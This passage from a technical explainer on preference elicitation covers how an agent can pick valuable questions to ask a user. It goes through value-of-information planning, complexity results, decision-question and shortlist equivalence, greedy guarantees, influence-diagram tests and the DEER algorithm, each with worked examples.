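- A decision ends the process, and its reward is its value to the user.

A solution gives the best action for every belief, so it covers what to ask and when to stop. The agent can compute it before meeting any user, then use it with whatever prior suits each one.

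In Boutilier's example, six outcomes are arranged in a ring. The user likes two neighboring outcomes, but the agent doesn't know which two. Each liked outcome is worth about 0.95, and each of the other four in the ring is worth about 0.05. For each neighboring pair, the agent can make a decision that leads to either outcome with equal probability. It can also choose a safe seventh outcome, worth about 0.75.

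If the agent asks about one outcome and learns that the user likes it, two pairs remain possible. The decision for either pair is worth 0.95 if that pair is the right one and 0.5 if the other is, or about 0.73 on average. The safe outcome, worth 0.75, is still better, so no single question has any value, and an agent using one-step choice asks nothing. But two or three accurate answers would identify the pair and raise the value to 0.95. Each question subtracts only 0.02 from that value, so asking is clearly worthwhile.

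Standard POMDP solvers can't handle this formulation well. Those for finite problems rely on the value function being made of flat pieces, like the two straight stretches in the travel assistant's graph. Boutilier's agent considers a continuous range of utility functions and can ask about any threshold, so its value function has no convenient form. The belief also becomes difficult to store. Boutilier described it as a mixture of simple distributions, and each answer could split every one of them in two, so a single distribution could become up to 1,024 after ten questions.

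Finite problems can also take a long time to solve. Cohn notes that the running time of POMDP methods is often exponential in the number of possible observations, and that researchers usually test them on problems with few possible observations. Krause and Guestrin point out that the number of states is exponential in the number of unknown facts. Twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million states, and the time to solve a POMDP can be exponential in the number of states. A general solver also doesn't use the fact that the true model stays the same throughout, which Cohn considers the main difference between choosing questions and other planning problems.

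Boutilier approximated the value function instead. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main computation took 3.3 hours on a PC of the time, and the average error was about 2.5 per cent. After that, the agent could choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, each step of the computation took nearly eight times as long. The approximation was also so rough that the agent often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

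### Which problems an agent can solve exactly

Krause and Guestrin found a family of problems in which an agent can plan its observations exactly in a reasonable time. The agent faces n uncertain quantities, such as the temperature in a building at each hour of the day, and can observe some of them within a budget B. It then makes a separate decision about each quantity, and the value of that decision depends only on that quantity. The total value is the sum of the values of these decisions.

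The quantities have to form a *chain*, in which each depends on the rest only through its immediate neighbors. Observing one quantity then makes those before it independent of those after it. For example, once the agent knows the temperature at noon, the morning's readings no longer help it predict the afternoon's temperatures. The agent can therefore work out the value of each stretch between two observed points separately, store it, and combine the stretches into a plan for the whole day.

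Choosing the best fixed set of observations this way takes about Bn³/6 evaluations of the expected reward for one quantity. Finding the best conditional plan, where each observation can depend on earlier results, takes at most about d³B²n³/6 evaluations, where d is the largest number of values a quantity can have. With 24 hours, 10 possible temperatures and a budget of 5 readings, this limit is about 58 million evaluations. There are about 4.3 billion ways to choose five hours and assign a temperature to each. If the budget rises to 10 readings, the limit quadruples and the number of combinations grows to about 2 × 10^16.

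Exact planning can give better results than picking observations one at a time. In one experiment, the program could ask an expert whether particular bases in a DNA sequence belonged to a certain kind of region. With six questions, exact planning had a 25 per cent lower classification error than picking questions one at a time.

The method extends to trees with a small, fixed number of branches, but Krause and Guestrin prove that slightly more general structures are much harder. One is the *Naive Bayes* model, in which there is one hidden quantity and the observations are independent of each other once its value is known. Another is the *polytree*, a network of dependencies without loops. In all these cases the quantities take finitely many values:

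| Structure | Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, or tree with few branches | Find the best set of observations or the best conditional plan | Polynomial time |
| Naive Bayes | Compute the value of a given set of observations | #P-complete |
| Naive Bayes | Decide whether any set within the budget reaches a given value | PP-hard |
| Naive Bayes | Find the best conditional plan | PP-hard |
| Polytree | Decide whether any set within the budget reaches a given value | NP^PP-complete |
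| Polytree | Find the best conditional plan | NP^PP-hard |
| Two chains that affect each other | Decide whether any set within the budget reaches a given value | NP^PP-complete |

A typical #P-complete problem is to count the ways of setting a logical formula's variables to true or false that make the formula true. The corresponding PP problem is to decide whether more than half of the possible settings do. The NP^PP problem is to find settings for half of the variables such that most settings of the other half make the formula true. Computer scientists believe that this is much harder than ordinary NP-complete problems.

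The result for computing the value of a given set is the most surprising, because updating a belief in a Naive Bayes model is easy. The difficulty comes from the 2^m possible sets of answers to m yes-or-no questions. In the proof, Krause and Guestrin turn a formula into a set of observations that yields a reward only if every result is positive. They choose the numbers so that the expected reward equals the number of ways to make the formula true, so computing the value means counting them.

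Unless P = NP, no fast method can approximate the value to within any fixed factor either, because the expected reward is zero exactly when the formula cannot be satisfied. An agent can still estimate the value to within a small absolute error by sampling, but the estimate is not very informative when most of the value depends on a very unlikely set of answers.

Despite these theorems, a single question isn't hard to value in a Naive Bayes model when there are few decisions to compare, because the agent only has to go through the question's k answers. The proof also uses a hidden quantity whose number of possible values grows with the size of the formula, so it doesn't cover a fact with only two values, such as whether the user has an early deadline. For such a fact and many independent answers, Heckerman and colleagues avoid going through all 2^m combinations of answers by treating the total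 weight of the evidence as approximately normally distributed.

The positive results for chains require the agent to observe the quantities in the chain without error and to make a separate decision about each. Users often give unreliable answers, and an assistant often must make one decision that depends on several facts, as with the taxis. Tolpin and Shimony note that choosing a single item after measuring some of the candidates is NP-hard even when the items' values form a chain, and remains hard when the values are independent.

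## Which questions can be left out without losing value?

Searching a large question set takes less work if the agent can tell in advance that some questions can't be better than the rest. In 2014, Cohn and colleagues proved that an agent that can ask one question with k possible answers only has to consider decision questions, which have the form "Which of these k decisions is best?" For every belief and every finite set of decisions, the best decision question has at least as high an EVOI as any other question with k answers.

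The result covers questions about facts, tastes and thresholds, however the agent words them. A reward has infinitely many possible thresholds, but no question about one of them is better than the best question on a finite list of decision questions. The theorem assumes that the user always correctly names the best of the k decisions.

### Replacing each answer with a decision

The original proof sorts the models by how they rank the decisions. A shorter argument comes from Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, who use it for a closely related result:

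1. Take any question q with k answers. For each answer j, let uⱼ be the decision the agent would make after hearing it.
2. Replace q with the question "Which of these k decisions is best?"
3. Suppose model ω is true. After the old question, the agent makes decision uⱼ with probability Pr(q = j | ω), so it can expect a weighted average of the values V(uⱼ, ω). After the new question, it can take the decision the user names and get the highest of those values. The highest of several numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them.
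4. This is true under every model, so it is also true on average over the agent's belief.

In symbols, with both outer sums over all models ω and the inner sum over the answers j = 1 to k:

Σ ψ(ω) · Σ Pr(q = j | ω) · V(uⱼ, ω) ≤ Σ ψ(ω) · max over j of V(uⱼ, ω)

The left side is the expected value of deciding after the old question. The new question is worth at least as much as the right side, and sometimes more, because the agent can learn from the user's choice that a decision outside the k is better. If two answers lead to the same decision, the agent can fill the empty place with any other decision without losing value.

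In the travel example, the assistant books the flight if the trip is for a meeting and the train if it isn't. The replacement for the meeting question is therefore "train or flight?":

| Question | Value if later is fine (probability 0.8) | Value if before noon (probability 0.2) | Expected value after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the trip for a meeting? | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 8.44 |
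| Train or flight? | 10 | 6 | 9.2 |

The EVOI rises from 0.44 to 1.2 because the assistant no longer books a flight for people whose meeting is in the afternoon or a train for people who have another reason to arrive early.

The replacement uses only decisions that the agent can make, so, as Viappiani and Boutilier note, a question about an imaginary product can never beat the best question about real ones. This is convenient because behavioral scientists often criticize questions about hypothetical items.

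### The best question is also the best shortlist

The theorem narrows the search, but the agent must still do a planning run for every answer to every decision question. An earlier paper, *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010), removed the need for these runs by showing that the best decision question is also the best set of options to recommend.

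Suppose a website shows its user a shortlist S of k options and the user simply takes the best one. The expected value of the shortlist is

F(S) = Σ ψ(ω) · max over u in S of V(u, ω), summing over all models ω

If the agent uses the same set as a question, it learns which option the user prefers and can either follow that choice or decide otherwise. The set is therefore at least as valuable when used as a question as when used as a shortlist. The replacement step turns any question into a shortlist that is worth at least as much as the question. The best shortlist and the best question therefore have the same value, and an agent that finds the best shortlist has also found a best question.

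The agent has to compare all m of its possible decisions after each answer if it values a set as a question. If it values the set as a shortlist instead, it only has to compare the k options on the list under each model, without planning or updating its belief.

One of the examples in the 2020 paper has five options, each with a score on two features. The user gives weight w to the first feature and 1 − w to the second, and w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The scores are (0.35, 0.68) for A, (0.9, 0.2) for B, (0, 0.75) for C, (1, 0) for D and (0.5, 0.3) for E. Without asking, the best choice is B, worth 0.55. Four of the ten possible pairs are:

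| Pair | Value as a shortlist | Expected value after asking | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.521 | 0.622 | 0.072 |
| B and C | 0.654 | 0.662 | 0.112 |
| A and D | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.124 |
| C and E | 0.507 | 0.673 | 0.123 |

If the agent starts by asking about A and C, a user who prefers A probably cares enough about the first feature that B would be even better. The agent therefore replaces the pair with B and C. Replacing again gives A and D, the best pair, and further replacements change nothing.

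The pair C and E is nearly the best question but the worst of the ten shortlists. The value of a shortlist is therefore a reliable guide to the best question, but it gives only a lower limit on the value of questions in general. Computing that limit requires no planning.

The same equivalence holds for agents that minimize their largest possible regret, if they also judge the shortlist and the question by the worst case.

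### Adding one option at a time

There are about m^k possible shortlists, and finding the best one is NP-complete if k can grow with the problem. A much faster method works well because shortlists have diminishing returns. A function F of sets is *submodular* if adding an item to a set never raises F by more than adding the same item to a smaller set contained in it:

F(S ∪ {u}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {u}) − F(T), whenever S is contained in T

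Shortlists satisfy this condition because, under any given model, a new option helps only by the amount it beats the best option already on the list. As the list grows, its best option is likely to get better and can't get worse, so the gain from adding a given new option can't increase. This is still true when the gain is averaged over the models.

The diminishing returns here apply to options within one question. Two separate questions can still be worth more together than the sum of their values, like the questions about the two taxi passengers.

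The *greedy algorithm* starts with the best single decision, then repeatedly adds whichever option raises the value of the shortlist most, until there are k. With 1,000 options and k = 3, it values 2,997 sets, while an exhaustive search values more than 166 million. If l is the work of one belief update, the running times are:

| Method | Work | Multiple of l for m = 1,000, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Value every set as a question | O(m^(k+1) · kl) | 3 trillion |
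| Value every set as a shortlist | O(m^k · kl) | 3 billion |
| Greedy algorithm | O(k² · ml) | 9,000 |

The agent can save more work by remembering how much each option would have added in an earlier round. Because of diminishing returns, an option can't add more than that now, so the agent can skip it if another option already adds more.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, reported these computing times:

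| Method | 187 options | 506 options |
|---|---|---|
| Value every set as a question | 30 minutes | 2 weeks |
| Value every set as a shortlist | 7 minutes | 2 days |
| Greedy algorithm | 1.02 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| Repeated replacement | 0.15 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

Treating questions as shortlists made the exact search four to seven times faster, much less than the factor of m in the formulas. This may be because planning over a few hundred listed options is quick compared with updating the belief. The saving should be larger when planning is slow.

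Repeated replacement, the fastest method, applies the step from the proof until the set stops changing. It has no comparable guarantee and can stop at a poor set. In the worst case, the final set contains only the best single decision, which isn't a question. Starting from options that are each best for some randomly drawn model avoids that outcome.

The greedy algorithm can also miss the best shortlist. In another example from the 2020 paper, half the customers for a laptop are video editors who care only about speed, and half are traveling executives who care only about battery life. Two of the four laptops are extreme and two are moderate. Each moderate laptop is worth 0.55 on average, slightly more than either extreme one. Listing the two laptops with the highest averages therefore gives a shortlist of both moderate ones, worth 0.6. The greedy algorithm starts with a moderate laptop and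 adds an extreme one, which raises the value to 0.8, but the best shortlist is the two extreme laptops, worth 1.

### Does the guarantee cover the gain from asking?

The greedy algorithm always reaches at least a fraction 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k of the best possible value. That fraction is 75 per cent for k = 2 and 70 per cent for k = 3, and it never drops below 63 per cent. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this bound in 1978 for submodular functions that never fall as the set grows.

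Viappiani and Boutilier prove this for the total expected value after asking. Cohn and colleagues summarize the result as applying to EVOI, which is only the gain over deciding now, but the guarantee doesn't carry over to the gain. In the travel example, the best question leads to an expected value of 9.2, and 75 per cent of that is 6.9. The assistant can get 8 without asking anything, so the guarantee doesn't ensure any gain from asking. The guarantee also assumes that values are never negative, and adding 100 to every value changes the guarantee but not EVOI.

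An invented example shows that the stronger statement can fail. The assistant has to book one of three hotels, and four types of user are equally likely:

| Hotel | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Old Town | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Harbor | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The greedy algorithm starts with Park and adds Old Town (Harbor would do equally well). Only the second type of user prefers Old Town to Park. If the user names Park, the assistant's best booking is still Park, so the expected value after asking is 8.25. Asking "Old Town or Harbor?" would have raised the expected value to 10. The greedy question achieves 82.5 per cent of the best total, which satisfies the guarantee, but its EVOI is 2.25, only 56 per cent of the possible 4.

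A weaker guarantee does hold for the gain. With k = 2, the greedy algorithm always achieves at least half of the highest possible EVOI. Let a be the best single decision and let c and d be the best pair. By diminishing returns, the gains from adding c and d to a separately sum to at least the gain from adding both. A shortlist of all three is worth at least as much as c and d alone, so the two gains sum to at least the highest possible EVOI. The larger of the two is therefore at least half of it, and the greedy algorithm picks the option with the largest gain. In the hotel example, the algorithm's share of the highest possible EVOI approaches 50 per cent as Park's advantage over the other two hotels shrinks.

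For larger k, the same reasoning guarantees a fraction 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^(k − 1) of the highest possible EVOI. This is 56 per cent for k = 3 and approaches 63 per cent as k grows.

### When users choose the wrong option

If the user sometimes makes mistakes, picking each wrong option with the same small probability, the best shortlist of at most k options is still the best question of that size. But adding an option can now lower a shortlist's value, because it gives the user another way to go wrong. The ordinary greedy guarantee no longer applies, and a randomized version of the greedy algorithm guarantees only about 37 per cent of the best possible value on average.

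In the logistic model, where users are more likely to make mistakes between options of similar value, the best shortlist may not be the best question. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that its value is below the best question's by at most a fixed amount, 0.279τ for k = 2, where τ is the temperature. The loss is limited because users rarely make big mistakes, and small ones do little harm.

The limit can still be large compared with the gain from asking. In the five-option example with τ at 1, it is 0.279, more than twice the 0.124 that the best two-answer question would gain if users made no mistakes. At that noise level, the best shortlist is A and B, with an EVOI of 0.005, while the best question is about C and D, with an EVOI of 0.020. Asking about the best shortlist would therefore lose three quarters of an already small gain.

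They also simulated users who gave noisy answers while choosing among 506 houses. The greedy algorithm ignored the noise when choosing its questions. It usually found the best house, but in a few runs it settled on a worse one. They concluded that the theoretical guarantee may not be enough in practice.

Errors in users' answers also limit where the theorem about decision questions applies, because it assumes that the user answers the decision question perfectly. People may find a factual question easier. A truthful answer to the noon question is worth 1.2, but an answer to "train or flight?" is worth only 0.76 under the logistic model with τ at 2. An assistant that used the theorem to rule out all factual questions would have discarded the more valuable question in this case.

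### Several rounds as one question

If an agent asks n questions with k answers each, choosing each question in light of the previous answers, there are k^n possible sequences of answers. Cohn and colleagues treat each sequence as a single answer, so the whole plan has the same EVOI as one question with k^n answers. By their first theorem, no such question is better than the best decision question with k^n options.

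The agent can split that large question into n smaller ones. With two yes-or-no questions, it splits the best set of four decisions into two pairs and asks the user which pair contains the best decision. It then asks which decision in that pair is better. In general, the agent only needs to ask which of k groups contains the best decision, with at most k^(n − 1) decisions in each group.

Questions that compare single decisions are no longer enough. Suppose the user could rank four decisions in any order. Comparing two decisions can rule out only one, so after two comparisons at least two could still be the best. Two questions about groups of decisions always identify the best one.

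Suppose the decisions are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0, with every order equally likely. Without asking, any decision has an expected value of 1.5.

| First question | EVOI of this question alone | Expected value after the best second question |
|---|---|---|
| Is A better than B? | 0.83 | 2.75 |
| Is the best decision in {A, B} or {C, D}? | 0.5 | 3 |

An agent using one-step choice would start by comparing A with B, because that question is worth more on its own. It could not then reach the full 3 with its second question. The difference grows with more decisions. To be certain of finding the best of 1,000 decisions when any order is possible, an agent needs 999 comparisons of single decisions but only 10 questions about groups.

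To plan n rounds, the agent can use the greedy algorithm to find k^n good options and then split them into groups. This takes O(k^(2n) · ml) work. For three yes-or-no questions and 1,000 decisions, the agent must value about 8,000 shortlists. The work still grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and the guarantee again applies to the total rather than the gain. The number of rounds is also fixed in advance, so the agent can't use this method to decide when to stop.

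### Discarding questions without any numbers

An agent can sometimes rule out a question just by knowing which quantities influence which others. An *influence diagram* shows these relationships with arrows between three kinds of node: uncertain quantities, decisions and values. An arrow into a decision means that the agent observes that quantity before deciding. An observation is useless if, given everything else the agent observes, it carries no information about any value that the decision can affect.

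The test for this, which Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed in 2000, follows the paths from the observation to those values, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The agent's decision and its other observations count as known. A path is blocked in either of two cases:

- It passes through a known node where the two arrows don't both point inward.
- It passes through a node where both arrows point inward, and neither that node nor anything downstream of it is known.

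If every path is blocked, the test deletes the arrow from the observation to the decision. It then starts again, because deleting one arrow can make another observation useless.

Suppose the assistant already knows whether its user has an early deadline. The purpose of the trip affects the value of the booking only through that deadline, so asking whether the trip is for a meeting can't help, whatever the probabilities are.

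Repeating the test matters when there are several decisions, because leaving out one piece of information can make another unnecessary. Suppose the assistant sees which of two colleagues are online, decides which one to ask about the user's favorite seat, and then books the transport. The colleague's reply can't improve the booking, so it can be left out. The choice of colleague then affects nothing of value, so when the test is repeated, the information about who is online can be left out too.

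Nilsson and Lauritzen proved that their test never discards a useful observation. Two decades later, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, proved that no test based on the diagram alone could safely discard more. Whenever the test keeps an observation of an uncertain quantity, some probabilities and values make that observation worth having. In the simplest case, the observation is a coin toss and the agent scores 1 if its decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. Seeing the coin raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1.

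The proof is harder when there are several decisions, because a later decision can make up for an earlier one made without some piece of information. Showing that an observation can be valuable to the first decision therefore requires constructing problems in which the later decisions can't make up for the missing observation.

The result applies to *soluble* diagrams, in which the agent can work out the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. Every agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions meets this condition. For agents that forget important observations, *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) proves that some conditions in a proposed test are necessary, but does not prove this for the rest.

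The test may keep an observation that is worthless in a particular problem. For example, it keeps an answer to the noon question that is right 60 per cent of the time, because the answer is informative about the deadline, but its EVOI is zero. The result also depends on which other observations are in the diagram. If the assistant drew the noon question as already answered, the test would discard the meeting question, which would be a mistake if the assistant then decided not to ask about noon. The test is therefore safest for facts the agent already has, and for questions that remain useless whatever else the agent asks.

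### Questions that people cannot answer

The theorems account only for how many possible answers a question has, not how hard it is for the user to choose among them. Comparing two flats with thirty features each takes effort, even with only two possible answers. Vendrov and colleagues note that comparing complete items can be impractical when the system reads them aloud, and instead ask about items with only a few features specified. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that questions about groups of decisions would be harder still, unless the groups match categories people already understand. "Would you rather live in the center or the suburbs?" uses such categories, but the groups the algorithm produces may have nothing in common that a user would recognize.

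An agent that asks about features instead of whole items can't assume that the best question is also the best shortlist. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023), which studies questions about subjective properties of items, notes that the two are equivalent when the questions are about items and don't involve attributes. For other questions, a system may have to choose between showing good options and learning more about the user.

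There can also be too many decisions even for the greedy algorithm, whose computation grows in proportion to m. The 20-state problem has about a trillion policies, so finding the best second policy to add to a question would take about 35 years at one millisecond per policy. Few users could compare two complete policies anyway. The agent instead has to construct the policies by planning, then look for a question that serves a similar purpose and that people can answer.

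## How can an agent find a good question with fewer planning computations?

An agent that computes the EVOI of 500 questions, each with four possible answers, needs 2,000 planning runs before it can ask one. It needs far fewer if it uses a quicker method than planning to select which questions to evaluate, or to choose the question directly. Several methods do this, but each can pick a poor question when its quicker calculation doesn't reflect what matters to the decision.

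### Filtering questions with a cheap score

The simplest method is to rank all the questions by a score that requires no planning, then compute EVOI only for the few at the top. Cohn, Durfee and Singh tried this in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* with an agent that asks the user, "What would you do in this situation?" The agent knows how the world works but not what the user wants, and has a finite list of reward functions the user might have. Before asking anything, it solves the MDP for each reward function and stores the results.

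The easily computed score comes from an earlier method called Active Sampling. It measures how much the best action in a state varies across the stored solutions. The score is high if turning left is best under half of the likely reward functions and turning right is best under the other half, and zero if the same action is best under all of them. It doesn't account for whether the agent will ever reach that state, or how much harm a wrong action would do there.

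Cohn and colleagues first compared Active Sampling with full EVOI in Puddle World, a grid of 441 squares with two hidden centers, each of which makes the squares around it either good or bad to be in. There were 2,500 possible reward functions. The agent asked up to five questions, choosing each as if it were the last. EVOI always chose the better first question, but the later ones depended on the discount factor:

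| Discount factor | Comparison after the first question |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | EVOI better throughout; Active Sampling about as good as random questions |
| 0.9 | EVOI better for questions 2 to 4 |
| 0.99 | Active Sampling better for questions 4 and 5 |
| 0.999 | EVOI better again |

With a discount factor of 0.2, only the squares near the start matter, but the agent using Active Sampling asked about uncertain squares wherever they were. At 0.999, the reward for staying in a good place is much larger than any losses on the way there, so the agent using EVOI focused its questions on finding that place. At 0.99, the squares differed less in importance, so Active Sampling did less harm by ignoring those differences.

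The next test of the filter used a driving simulation, in which the agent changed lanes among cars moving at random speeds and had to learn which of 1,000 reward functions matched the user's preferences. Scoring a question with Active Sampling was about 200 times faster than computing its EVOI. The hybrid method ranked 16 random questions with Active Sampling, then computed the EVOI of each, starting from the top, until its time ran out.

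Active Sampling alone did better than EVOI alone when the agent had less than about three seconds to choose a question, and worse when it had more time. The hybrid matched or beat both at every time limit. It also beat both when the agent asked a series of questions with about two seconds to choose each. In that test, the hybrid computed EVOI for only two of its 16 questions, and the ranking added about 4 per cent to the computing time. An agent that computed EVOI for four random questions, which took twice as long, did better than the hybrid from the third question on.

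The number of planning runs depends on the length of the shortlist, not on how many questions the agent could ask. But the shortlist may not include a good question. If the travel assistant filtered by information gain and kept one question, it would keep the one about window seats and discard both useful ones. If it kept two, it would also keep the noon question, which it would then choose using EVOI.

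Cohn proves a limit on how much value an agent can lose by acting under uncertainty, based on disagreement about which action is best. The loss is at most (1 − e^(−H)) × N times the difference between the highest and lowest possible values, where H is the highest entropy about the best action in any state, in natural logarithms, and N is the number of reward functions. With 1,000 reward functions, H has to fall below about 0.001 before this limit is smaller than the whole range of values, so the limit is of little use for an agent that still has something to ask.

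### Starting from the ideal question

A realtor who has time to show a customer only one of two neighborhoods doesn't go through every question in the language. She starts from the choice she wants settled, notices that one neighborhood has better schools, and asks whether the customer has children. Cohn uses this example to motivate an algorithm called Directed Expected Entropy Reduction (DEER), which has two steps:

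1. Find the best decision question, d∗, whether or not the user could answer it. No question with the same number of answers can be worth more, as the previous section explained.
2. Among the questions the agent can really ask, choose the one whose answer would best predict the user's answer to d∗.

For the second step, the agent picks the question q with the lowest remaining entropy about the answer to d∗:

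H(d∗ | q) = Σ Pr(q = j) · H(d∗ | q = j), summing over the answers j = 1 to k

In the travel example, d∗ is "train or flight?" Perhaps the assistant can't ask this because the user hasn't seen the timetable. Before asking anything, the assistant has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about how the user would answer it.

| Question | Uncertainty left about "train or flight?" | EVOI |
|---|---|---|
| Must you be there before noon? | 0 | 1.2 |
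| Is the trip for a meeting? | 0.47 bits | 0.44 |
| Window or aisle? | 0.72 bits | 0 |

DEER picks the noon question, or the meeting question if the noon question isn't available.

All the planning happens in the first step, where the agent can search for the best shortlist instead of planning after every answer. In the second step, the agent still considers every question but only calculates probabilities. It doesn't have to update its belief separately for each question, because H(d∗ | q) = H(q | d∗) − H(q) + H(d∗). It can update its belief once for each of the k answers to d∗, then check how well each of these beliefs predicts the answer to q. Doubling the number of questions doubles the work in this quick second step but adds no planning.

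### How much value can the substitute lose?

If the remaining entropy about d∗ is h, again in natural logarithms, the question DEER picks is worth less than the best available question by at most

(1 − e^(−h)) · (Vmax − Vmin)

where Vmax and Vmin are the highest and lowest values any decision can have. The proof uses the fact that a distribution with entropy h gives its most likely outcome a probability of at least e^(−h). After hearing the answer to q, the agent could take the option in d∗ that the user would most likely have named. It would be wrong with probability at most 1 − e^(−h), and a wrong choice can't lose more than the whole range of values.

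This limit is usually too loose to be useful. For the meeting question, h is 0.32 and the limit is 2.8, but the true loss from asking it instead of d∗ is 0.76, and no question in the example is worth more than 1.2. The limit drops below 1.2 only when h is below about 0.13, and even a 90 per cent accurate answer to the noon question leaves about twice that much uncertainty.

If the agent builds the ideal question greedily and then improves it by repeated replacement, the limit rises by another 37 per cent of the range of values. Cohn derives this from a greedy guarantee for EVOI, but the hotel example in the previous section shows that this guarantee is false. The result still holds, because subtracting Vmin from every value changes neither the questions nor their EVOI, and the correct guarantee, which is for the total expected value, then gives the same 37 per cent.

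### Testing DEER on housing

The experiments concern an agent that has to recommend a home but may not be able to ask about the homes it can recommend. Cohn gives the example of a user moving from Chicago to Boston, who can judge homes in the first city but not in the second. In the experiments, all the homes came from a dataset of 506 Boston suburbs. The agent could recommend one of 15, and each question asked the user to compare two homes from another set. Cohn ran 300 trials for each setting and compared DEER with:

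- an exhaustive search for the question with the highest EVOI
- a method that reduces uncertainty about which of all 15 homes is best
- a shortcut that treats the homes in the questions as if they were the ones to recommend
- random questions

When both sets of homes were random, DEER came closest to exhaustive search. The ideal question was worth 0.9 on average, clearly more than the best question the agent could ask. So DEER did well even though it seldom had a close match for the ideal question, and it lost much less value than its theoretical limit allowed. Reducing uncertainty about all 15 homes worked nearly as well as DEER when the agent could ask about only a few homes, but fell behind as the number it could ask about grew.

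In a second test, the questions used homes from among the 15. DEER's lead over the uncertainty method widened, but the shortcut now did about as well as DEER. An agent may not need DEER if its questions concern roughly the same options as its decision.

### When the ideal question is out of reach

Cohn then designed a test to make DEER fail. Two of the 15 homes were risky. Each scored −20 on one of two unusual features and 10 on the other. On average they were bad choices, but for a user with the right tastes, one of them would be far better than any other home. The ideal question was therefore which of the two the user would prefer. The homes the agent could ask about barely differed in those two features, so no available question revealed much about how the user valued them.

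DEER still chose questions to learn about the risky homes. When Cohn scaled the two features in the questions to less than 0.3 of their normal size, DEER did worse than the method that reduced uncertainty about all the homes. Below 0.2, it also did worse than the shortcut, and at zero it was no better than random.

Even when the features were large enough to be useful, DEER often selected the wrong kind of question about them. It tended to select balanced questions, where either answer revealed a little about the ideal question, while exhaustive search tended to select lopsided ones, where the less likely answer was strong enough evidence to justify recommending a risky home. The agent recommended a risky home about a third of the time with the best available questions, compared with about a fifth with DEER's.

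A smaller example in the dissertation shows the same weakness, although Cohn uses it to argue the opposite. There are three equally likely models, three gambles and a safe option worth 0. Gamble 1 is worth 1 under model 1, gamble 2 is worth 2 under model 2, gamble 3 is worth 3 under model 3, and each gamble is worth −300 under the other two models. The ideal question is "gamble 3 or the safe option?", but the agent can ask only the two questions in this table. A user who finds both options equally bad picks one at random.

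| Question | EVOI | Uncertainty left about the best decision | Uncertainty left about the ideal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 or the safe option? | 0.33 | 0.67 bits | 0.67 bits |
| Gamble 2 or gamble 3? | 0 | 0.92 bits | 0.46 bits |

Working out the entropies shows that DEER would ask the second question and that an agent reducing uncertainty about the best decision would ask the first, the reverse of what Cohn concludes. The second question scores well under DEER because, if the user picks gamble 2, the agent can be sure that the answer to the ideal question would have been "the safe option". But if the user picks gamble 3, that gamble still has a one-in-three chance of losing 300, so the agent keeps to the safe option whichever gamble the user picks.

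### Computing time

The exact form of DEER was slow in the housing tests, where the time it took to find the ideal question grew with the square of the number of homes to recommend. When Cohn built the ideal question greedily instead, the time hardly grew, and the chosen questions were worth about as much as the exact method's in all four tests.

Another approximation compares angles instead of entropies. If the user's preferences are a list of weights, a comparison of two homes splits the possible weights along a flat boundary. The agent picks the question whose boundary makes the smallest angle with the ideal question's boundary. With this method, computing time barely rose as the agent considered more questions. With both approximations, choosing a question took between 10 and 50 milliseconds, several orders of magnitude faster than exact DEER or exhaustive search. But in the tests with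 risky homes, the angle method was often worse than choosing questions at random unless the agent also built the ideal question greedily.

DEER was designed for problems where a single planning run is slow. Planning in these tests was quick because it meant comparing only 15 or 20 homes, so the tests don't measure how much time DEER would save when planning is slow.

### Building a question about policies

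To use DEER when the decision is a policy, the agent must first find the ideal question among a huge number of policies. Zhang and colleagues use the greedy algorithm to do this without listing the policies. The agent is unsure only about the reward function and has a finite list of candidates for it. It starts with the best policy for the average reward, then repeatedly looks for the policy that would add most to the question.

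Suppose the travel assistant is planning a tour for someone who equally likely cares about museums, food or hiking. The first tour in the question is worth 5 on average:

| Tour | Museums | Food | Hiking | Average | Gain from adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tour | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | |
| Another city tour | 7 | 7 | 0 | 4.67 | 0.67 |
| Mountain tour | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

The mountain tour has the lowest average but adds the most, because it is much better for hiking. This is easy to see with three tours, but an agent with a trillion policies needs a way to search for the best addition directly.

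Zhang and colleagues write the search as a *mixed-integer linear program*. This is an optimization problem in which all the relationships are linear and some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. It works as follows:

- The main unknowns are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. These numbers describe a policy, and its value under any reward function is a weighted sum of them.
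- The constraints make the numbers consistent with the transition function, so that the agent acts in a state as often as it arrives there.
- Each candidate reward function has a switch that is either 0 or 1. If it is 1, the program counts how much better the new policy is than the best one already in the question. If it is 0, the program counts nothing for that candidate.

The solver chooses the policy and the switches together to maximize the total gain, weighting each candidate by its probability. In the tour example, it would turn on the hiking switch and turn off the other two.

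Once the switches are set, finding the best policy for the average of the rewards whose switches are on is an ordinary planning problem. Setting the switches is the hard part, because n candidates give 2^n combinations, or 1,024 for 10 candidates and more than a billion for 30. A solver can usually rule out most combinations without trying them, but in the worst case its work grows exponentially with the number of candidates, though only polynomially with the number of states and actions.

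The greedy guarantee for the total expected value carries over to these questions.

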